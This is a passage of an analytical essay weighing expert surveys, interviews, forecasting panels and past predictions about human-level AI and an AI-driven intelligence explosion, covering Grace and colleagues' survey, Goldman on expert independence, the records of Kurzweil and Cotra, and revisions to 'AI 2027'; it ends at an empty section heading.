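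A speaker's motive gives listeners reason to discount claims they can't check, but it doesn't refute an argument. If a company says its new model has proved a theorem, anyone with a proof checker can find out whether the proof works, and the company's need for money doesn't affect the result. Motives matter more when the company says its next model will transform science, because nobody outside the company can check.

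Even then, a motive shows only that the claim might be exaggerated, and the exaggeration may be small. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, superforecasters and the general public had expected too little. By his account, what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Todd also has a stake in the result, because he argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he counts himself among those who were too cautious.

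### The largest survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers are now more than three years old and were given less than a year after ChatGPT launched. They show what researchers believed before most of the progress people are now arguing about.

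Only 15 percent of those invited took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. To keep people with strong opinions about the future of AI from dominating the sample, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic beforehand. They found no large bias from who chose to answer. But a review of AGI forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Paying participants can't fix this if optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

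The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would use it, and to assume that no disaster interrupted science. Their combined forecast gave it a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2116.

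Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the survey's dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions differed in small ways. The one about occupations, for example, didn't mention disasters and came after questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Respondents may also have imagined a job as more than the sum of its tasks. Advocates and sceptics can therefore cite the same survey for very different forecasts.

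A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how probable high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and this group put a 50 percent chance 34 years away. They gave the other half certain probabilities and asked for the years, and this group put a 50 percent chance 17 years away. The combined date for a 50 percent chance barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

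Three questions were about an intelligence explosion. The first gave the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI will speed up technology, including AI, and in under five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", and the median answer was "even chance", meaning 41 to 60 percent. This is weak evidence of how likely they thought such an acceleration was, because the argument says only that the loop "could" cause it, and a person can agree with that while thinking it improbable.

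The other two questions were about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years, and an 80 percent chance within 30. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, which is close to claim 4, the medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within 30. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall, but took the possibility seriously. Whether these researchers expected superintelligence to follow quickly depends heavily on what "quickly" means, since they thought it unlikely within two years but more likely than not within 30.

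Only 7.6 percent of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. As Grace and colleagues point out, this makes it less likely that enthusiasts filled the sample. It also means most answers came from people who know how AI works but had not thought much about the question.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

Field and colleagues chose people much closer to the subject. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 11 current or former researchers at leading laboratories, nine academics, and five people from other companies and non-profit organisations. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion that eventually no longer needs people, then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

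Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often that computing power would run short. These results are compatible, because someone who gives an explosion a one-in-ten chance might still think it an urgent risk. A headline could therefore accurately report either 20 worried experts or 16 doubtful ones.

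Researchers at the laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The laboratory researchers may know more. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Others said that firm believers leave universities to join the laboratories, which would fill the laboratories with believers whatever the evidence showed. Former staff offer a rough test of these two explanations, because they have worked inside and no longer depend on the job. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them.

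The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and people who think the idea is silly are less likely to spend an hour discussing it. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, although the interviewers asked for people who would disagree. A training programme for AI safety researchers paid for the study. One author identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants into the categories used in the charts. The study is useful as a record of people's reasons, but it can't show how common each view is.

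### A panel that keeps answering

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and can eventually score their forecasts. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

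The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen if it did.

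The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the event would happen by 2100. If it does, the median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. Once the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 is included, the date by which experts give the event a 50 percent chance falls in the late 2050s, though combining medians in this way is only approximate. Forecasters also have to predict one another's opinions, as they did for the Metaculus question with named judges, and a panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

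The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts put the probability of level 8 at 35 percent, level 9 at 24 percent and level 10 at 11 percent. Level 10 is the closest on the scale to the radical change in claim 5. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average forecast rose by 0.2 points for experts and almost 0.4 for superforecasters, who had started lower.

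The panel is less informative about the intelligence explosion itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the late 2025 round was designed to elicit forecasts about AI speeding up its own development. But the results it highlights are about a programming test, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations and data centres. These might all change if AI took over AI research, but each could also change for other reasons. METR (2025) and the institute asked about the speed-up more directly in a pilot survey, but only eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters took part.

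One of the panel's results shows how easily even a careful question can mislead readers. The institute described three scenarios for 2030 and, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Its report first presented the answer, 23 percent, as the chance that the experts gave to rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could answer 23 percent because she expects that share of the panel to call it rapid. Another could give the same answer because he thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* records, but maintained that its main findings still held.

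The experts on the panel also disagree widely. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

### When ten experts count as one

It is tempting to count heads on each side, but Goldman proves that this can go badly wrong. Suppose that two experts both endorse a claim. The likelihood ratio for hearing it from both is the ratio for the first expert multiplied by a second fraction:

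(probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true) ÷ (probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is false)

If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the second expert agrees with the first only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, as long as that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The second opinion counts only if the second expert is less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong.

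Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they reached their opinions independently. Suppose that an assessor gives the Singularity hypothesis a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent endorsements double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 99 percent. If one expert formed an opinion and the other nine repeat it, the same ten endorsements double the odds only once, to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent.

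Most experts fall between these extremes. If each of the nine followers thinks just critically enough to have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the ten together bring the probability to about 34 percent. A smaller group can also outweigh a larger one. Suppose the assessor hears from the expert, nine pure followers and three independent sceptics, each of whom is twice as likely to reject the hypothesis if it is false as if it is true. The probability falls to about 3 percent, even though believers outnumber sceptics ten to three.

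Goldman says an expert can be independent in two ways. They can reach their opinion by a separate route, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or they can start from someone else's argument, look hard for flaws its author missed, and accept it only if they find none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could treat experts as independent unless something suggested otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

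Surveys have this problem too. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many rough guesses can be quite accurate, but averaging only cancels out errors that differ from person to person. The wording of a question shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so asking ten times as many people would not have shown whether the right answer was 17 years or 34.

### How independent are the two camps?

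Believers in an intelligence explosion share many influences. Most have met the argument in a version that goes back to Good, often through Vinge or Yudkowsky, and many know one another. Open Philanthropy published the reports Karnofsky relied on and helped pay for the survey by Grace and colleagues. Researchers in the laboratories told Field and colleagues that people there regularly discuss self-improving AI and that their leaders encourage it. Karnofsky agrees with critics that the discussion is too "small, homogeneous and insular", though he argues against waiting for a consensus before acting.

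They also have some independence. Open Philanthropy sent several of its reports to outside machine-learning researchers, economists and other academics, and published the reviews, some of which disagreed on important points. That is Goldman's second route, at least for the reviewers who looked for flaws and ended up agreeing. The laboratories also compete, and each observes its own systems directly. If staff at three of them separately measured a speed-up in their own research, that would be close to three separate experiments, but it would be closer to one if they had all read the same essay and noticed the same trend in published test scores.

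Sceptics come from a wider range of fields, which can make them seem more independent. Marcus is a psychologist, Seth a neuroscientist, Crowcroft a specialist in communications systems and Klainerman a mathematician, and each gives different reasons. But they reject different parts of the hypothesis, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. Klainerman objects to claim 2, for example, while Crowcroft accepts much of it. Their opinions both count against the hypothesis as a whole, but partly offset each other on claim 2.

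Many less prominent sceptics may be repeating what their colleagues think. Academics told Field and colleagues that decades of broken promises have made their field wary of grand predictions about AI. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is still only one reason, however many professors share it. A doctoral student in the study doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem, and experts who have never considered an argument can't be counted as having found a flaw in it.

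Participants also reported that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was greater in China and parts of Europe than in Silicon Valley. Distance from Silicon Valley might make the sceptics less influenced by its enthusiasm, but researchers in China could equally be copying one another. In the 2023 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Both findings can be right, because someone can expect human-level AI soon and still doubt that it will cause an intelligence explosion.

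An assessor can judge how much an endorsement is worth by asking how the person came to the view and whether they would have noticed if their side were wrong. It is a good sign if they can name a point on which they disagree with their own camp, or a result that changed their mind. Written reasons also help. The Forecasting Research Institute found that panellists with similar forecasts often had very different reasons for them. For example, some expected companies to keep building data centres because of a financial bubble, and others because AI agents would earn a lot of money. People who make the same forecast for such different reasons are probably not copying each other, though at least one of them must be wrong about the cause.

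Agreement between the camps is harder to explain by copying or self-interest. In 15 of the 25 interviews, participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Seventeen described much the same path: AI first gets very good at programming, then takes over more and more of AI research. This supports claim 2, at least for the routine part of the work. Opinions on claim 4, that the process would then run away, still divided largely by where people worked.

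## How have past predictions turned out?

Expert opinion on the feedback loop divides largely by where people work, so it would help to know which side has been right before. People have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and some of those predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed. But the records are incomplete, and some of the people who scored the predictions made mistakes.

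### The 2012 database

Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Armstrong could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50 percent probability. He did not adjust dates for superintelligence or for AI slightly below the human level, because there were about as many of one as of the other. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean a range or an end date.

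Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so many of the experts must have been far off. Still, 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One popular explanation is that about twenty years is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. The predictions gave little support to another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they hope it will save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

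Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their time horizons varied in much the same way as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. But fifteen is a small sample, and it excludes most long-range predictions because their dates had not yet passed.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predict alike, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error. The main clue was that the public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to the false conclusion. Grace could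 spot the problem only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. The split between 21 of 62 and 13 of 33 is therefore unreliable, but the total, 34 of 95 predictions in one ten-year band, doesn't depend on who counted as an expert.

The database also treats a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie as a single prediction, although the survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. The dates in those public predictions were too early, but most of the computer scientists in Michie's survey apparently thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Early AI researchers may have a reputation for wild optimism largely because of the few who made their predictions in public.

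According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Grace later combined a cleaned-up version of the database with all the published surveys, and the predicted dates clustered around 2040 to 2050. The old saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away may not hold much longer. Someone who gave the usual estimate of 15 to 25 years in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, and several serious forecasts now fall in or near that range.

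### Can anyone predict an insight?

Armstrong and Sotala thought "grind" much easier to predict than insight, but they warned that a forecast based on grind deserves trust only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed. In many of the forecasts in their database, the forecaster skips this step and predicts that AI will arrive once computers can match the brain in speed or number of connections.

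Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

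The proof seems to have taken both laborious work and insight. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Breitner, who created one of the checking programs, calls the proof AI-written in *Riemann con leche* (2026). These accounts weaken Klainerman's objection that AI can't supply new ideas, although a person still chose the direction.

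If AI can find insights by trying huge numbers of ideas, insights may come to depend on computing power, and people could then predict them more as they predict grind. One theorem isn't enough to show this. Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was at least clearly stated and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody knows which insights, if any, human-level AI still needs.

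Even forecasts for the current year can look wrong within months. *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) recounts its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look decided the case was more ambiguous.

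### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In 1999, Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019, and Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade them. The volunteers found the 2009 predictions about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for a ten-year forecast. The 2019 predictions did much worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers judged a list of 105 statements, and about half of their verdicts were "false", 15 percent were "weakly false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

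The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements, most of them about virtual reality, such as one that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. They gave high marks to a prediction, far from obvious in 1999, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption and still have almost every move recorded in a database.

The scores depend heavily on the grading rules. Readers who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, noted that Armstrong and Kurzweil had divided the text into "predictions" at different points. They also asked whether a sentence like "X is Y" has to be true always, usually or just once. Another grader, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, put Kurzweil at 10 to 20 percent instead of more than 50. Kurzweil also has a stake in a good score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's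 Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures depend on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

Some of Kurzweil's readers think he is usually right but too early. If he is ten years early, most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should be true by 2029, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Two of them came true in 2020, when a pandemic made most teaching and most meetings remote, but this is little evidence for or against his method.

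Someone who noticed this habit in 2020 might reasonably have moved Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 or later. That correction now looks doubtful, because some forecasters expect human-level AI before 2029. A person's errors about consumer gadgets may be a poor guide to their errors about AI.

### Yudkowsky and a forecast that came out too late

In 2022, people who worry about AI risk argued over how much to defer to Yudkowsky, who had come to think AI would almost certainly kill everyone. A critic who had read his early writings reported that Yudkowsky had held a dramatic, confident belief about technology at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out to be wrong. As a young man, for example, he thought nanotechnology would probably wipe out humanity within about a decade. The critic admitted to hand-picking the examples, so they can't show how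 often Yudkowsky is wrong.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that most people with cleaner records have never made big claims. Yudkowsky developed many of the early arguments about AI risk, and a community has since moved towards his views. The defender thought a mixed track record was unavoidable in new fields. The critic answered that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5 percent or 99 percent.

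The critic and the defender both thought that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, so they disagreed less than it might seem. An assessor can accept both their points by using his work to decide which arguments to study and looking elsewhere for probabilities. His record is therefore a reason to take the intelligence explosion seriously, though it does little to justify his degree of certainty.

Yudkowsky did better when he criticised a forecast that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated when companies could afford that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Yudkowsky expected an earlier date because he thought either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones.

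Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Cotra's date to be about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected AI algorithms to become roughly 30 percent more efficient each year, but the improvement was closer to 200 percent. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computing power (the amount of computation, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. At the actual rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of 22. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

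By this account, Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but the new kind of method he thought might bring it hasn't appeared. The verdict is provisional because human-level AI hasn't arrived either. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped write a scenario with much earlier dates than Cotra's.

### What sceptics said AI could not do

Sceptics have been right to doubt many of the predicted dates. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and others named years that passed without the machines they expected. In 2011, a forecaster in the 2012 database expected AI to replace scientists within a decade, which did not happen either.

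Sceptics have done less well when they said what AI could never do, or what it would need first. Some of these claims can't be tested. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program that manipulates symbols doesn't understand them, however well it behaves, so no achievement by a machine could prove him wrong. Another philosopher, John Lucas, argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because any consistent formal system has a true statement about itself that it can't prove. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause problems for the programmers of advanced AI. Self-reference doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle so far.

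In 2012, the physicist David Deutsch argued that nobody could build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Laboratories have since built systems that write software and help prove famous theorems, mostly by making neural networks larger and training them better. Deutsch could still say that these systems aren't AI in his sense, but few people who took his claim at face value would have expected them to get this far.

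*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes a case study of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that programs built from explicit rules would not capture human understanding. Work on such programs did run into severe difficulties. Today's systems learn mostly from data, so Dreyfus's success in predicting those difficulties doesn't show that today's systems will stall too.

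Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was hitting a wall. Less than five years later, a system built on deep learning helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In fairness to Marcus, he wanted people to combine neural networks with tools that follow exact rules, and Lean is such a tool. But someone who heard in 2022 that deep learning was near its limits would have expected much less progress than has happened.

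The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his scepticism easier to check by publishing predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018, with dates as late as 2050. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, began grading them a year later and planned to do so annually. *My AI Predictions for 2027* also makes dated predictions: at the end of 2027, AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and will not have fully automated AI research. The prediction about automating research will be easier to grade, because "meaningfully" leaves plenty of room for argument.

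Anthropic has forecast that powerful AI will exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6 percent. Redwood Research considered the forecast imprecise and had to define "powerful AI" more exactly before estimating the chance.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median (the date by which he gave even odds) was 2028. Other team members had later medians. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

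The table tracks forecasts by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two forecasters with the longest published histories. It shows their median estimates of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Some reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models of progress in AI programming |
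| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model; slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress by coding agents |
| November 2026 | Near the end of 2027 | Near the end of 2027 | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

The last row is approximate because the project put the chance of this level of AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The earlier dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Several newspapers exaggerated the 2025 delay by comparing the original scenario's most likely year with the later medians.

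Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that progress on their numerical measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They had expected a score of 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than they had predicted. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of what was predicted. It called the scenario's mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects.

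Outsiders were more critical. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, raised detailed objections to the models behind the dates, and titotal thought most of them still stood after Lifland updated the models. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mainly from things like test scores and data centres. The AI 2027 team itself estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent as much as the team had predicted. One member replied that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures. But the research speed-up matters more for the Singularity hypothesis than revenue does.

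In November, the same measure moved ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress to calculate that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The scenario did not reach that level until five months later. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Even his version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent, and they concluded that the model was wrong.

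### Responsive or unreliable?

A forecaster who changes nothing in 19 months of surprising news is probably not paying attention, and one who changes their mind after every headline isn't useful either. A mathematical test can tell them apart. If someone's probabilities are sound, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change. For example, a forecaster who expects to be at 60 percent next month should already be at 60 percent today.

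A good forecaster's revisions don't predict one another, which limits how much the forecast should move. Suppose a person gives an event a probability *p*, revises it as news comes in, and ends at 1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't. The final value has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the squares of the revisions should add up to that amount on average. For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, that is 0.25. Each swing between 40 and 60 percent adds 0.04, so ten of them add 0.4 even before the answer is known. That could happen once by bad luck, but someone who does it on many questions is reacting to noise.

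Forecast revisions can look more dramatic than they are when they are stated as dates. If the chance of human-level AI is the same every year, moving the median from three years away to five lowers the probability of getting it within three years from 50 percent to 34 percent. The square of that change is about 0.026, a tenth of the total squared movement expected from a good forecaster who starts at 50 percent and updates until the outcome is known. Kokotajlo's move to later dates in 2025 was roughly this kind of small revision, though headlines treated it as a reversal.

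Lifland's earlier record is more worrying. Between 2021 and April 2025 he brought his median forward five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16. AI may have surprised him five times, but he may also have moved his median too little each time. He says he has forgotten exactly why he made two of the changes, and thinks one came partly from spending time with people who expected AI sooner. An assessor who treats his forecast and theirs as independent would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

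Other forecasters also changed their views. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how opinion shifted back in the second half of the year. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster revised his stated dates just by thinking about them more carefully, and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A forecast that can change this way, without new evidence, is less precise than it looks.

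The AI Futures Project does better than most on this point because it publishes its reasons for changing its forecasts. In April 2026, for example, it cited new measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. Readers can check those measurements and judge whether they justify a shift of a year and a half.

The November revision is harder to judge. If a rival model had given the speed-up a 20 percent chance, the observation would favour that model over Kokotajlo's by at least five to one, so a large change of mind was reasonable. But the revision depends heavily on a single uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from a 1.3-fold to a threefold increase in the overall pace. If METR later lowers its estimate, the forecasters should move their dates back, and an assessor should trust them less if they instead find a new reason to keep those dates.

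It is also too early to say which of the revisions were improvements. In August, Lifland was glad he had overruled a model that predicted a superhuman AI programmer in December 2028, because his own choice of 2030 looked better to him. By November, he expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, which would make the model's date closer than his.

### Good dates and bad theories

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have named the right year decades in advance. That would be impressive, but it would be little evidence that AI can then set off an intelligence explosion, because he got the date from long, smooth trends in technology. Good's date of 2000 was wrong, but this doesn't refute his argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. He may only have underestimated how long it would take to build the first.

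A forecast of how the speed of progress changes is a better test of the feedback loop. Someone who believes in a strong loop should expect AI research to speed up as AI does more of it, while someone who thinks computing power or new ideas are the main limit should expect a much smaller speed-up. "AI 2027" gave figures for this, so its record is worth following even for people who find its story far-fetched. If the 1.7-fold speed-up is real, it supports claim 3, that AI speeds up progress. The engineer who expects each gain to be half the size of the last could accept that speed-up without changing their mind about claim 4.

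Kokotajlo has made a similar distinction about his own work. His 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", mostly extended existing trends and held up well. He considers "AI 2027" more speculative because it extends trends for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. His success with the earlier scenario, and any success with the first two years of the later one, is evidence that he is good at extending trends. The explosion in "AI 2027" is set in a period that hasn't come yet.

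## Does accuracy on near questions show whose distant forecasts to believe?

Kokotajlo is good at extending trends, but that may not help him foresee what happens if the trends break. The same doubt applies to anyone with a good short-term record. To test whether skill carries over, researchers need people to answer near and distant questions at the same time. The researchers can then score the near answers and see what the people who did best on them predict for the distant questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected such answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

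### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other accounts give slightly different numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate the danger of man-made pandemics, gives a total of 170, half superforecasters and half experts. The experts mostly worked on AI, nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or similar subjects at universities, laboratories and think tanks.

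Participants forecast in several rounds from June to October. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who argued and revised their forecasts again. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

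The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

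Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format for some of this. They had argued in slow comment threads with people they knew only by username, and one recalled waiting so long for feedback that he forgot his own reasoning. A commenter also pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. The experts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

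The risk estimates also seem to reflect more than people's knowledge of AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, so some of them may think the world is more dangerous in general. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested this.

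The tournament's questions covered catastrophes and AI milestones, which bear only partly on the Singularity hypothesis. One forecaster might give a low risk of extinction because they expect an intelligence explosion that goes well for humanity, while another might give a high risk because they fear that terrorists will use ordinary AI to design a disease. The milestone questions are more useful because they at least show who foresaw how fast AI would improve.

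### The first results

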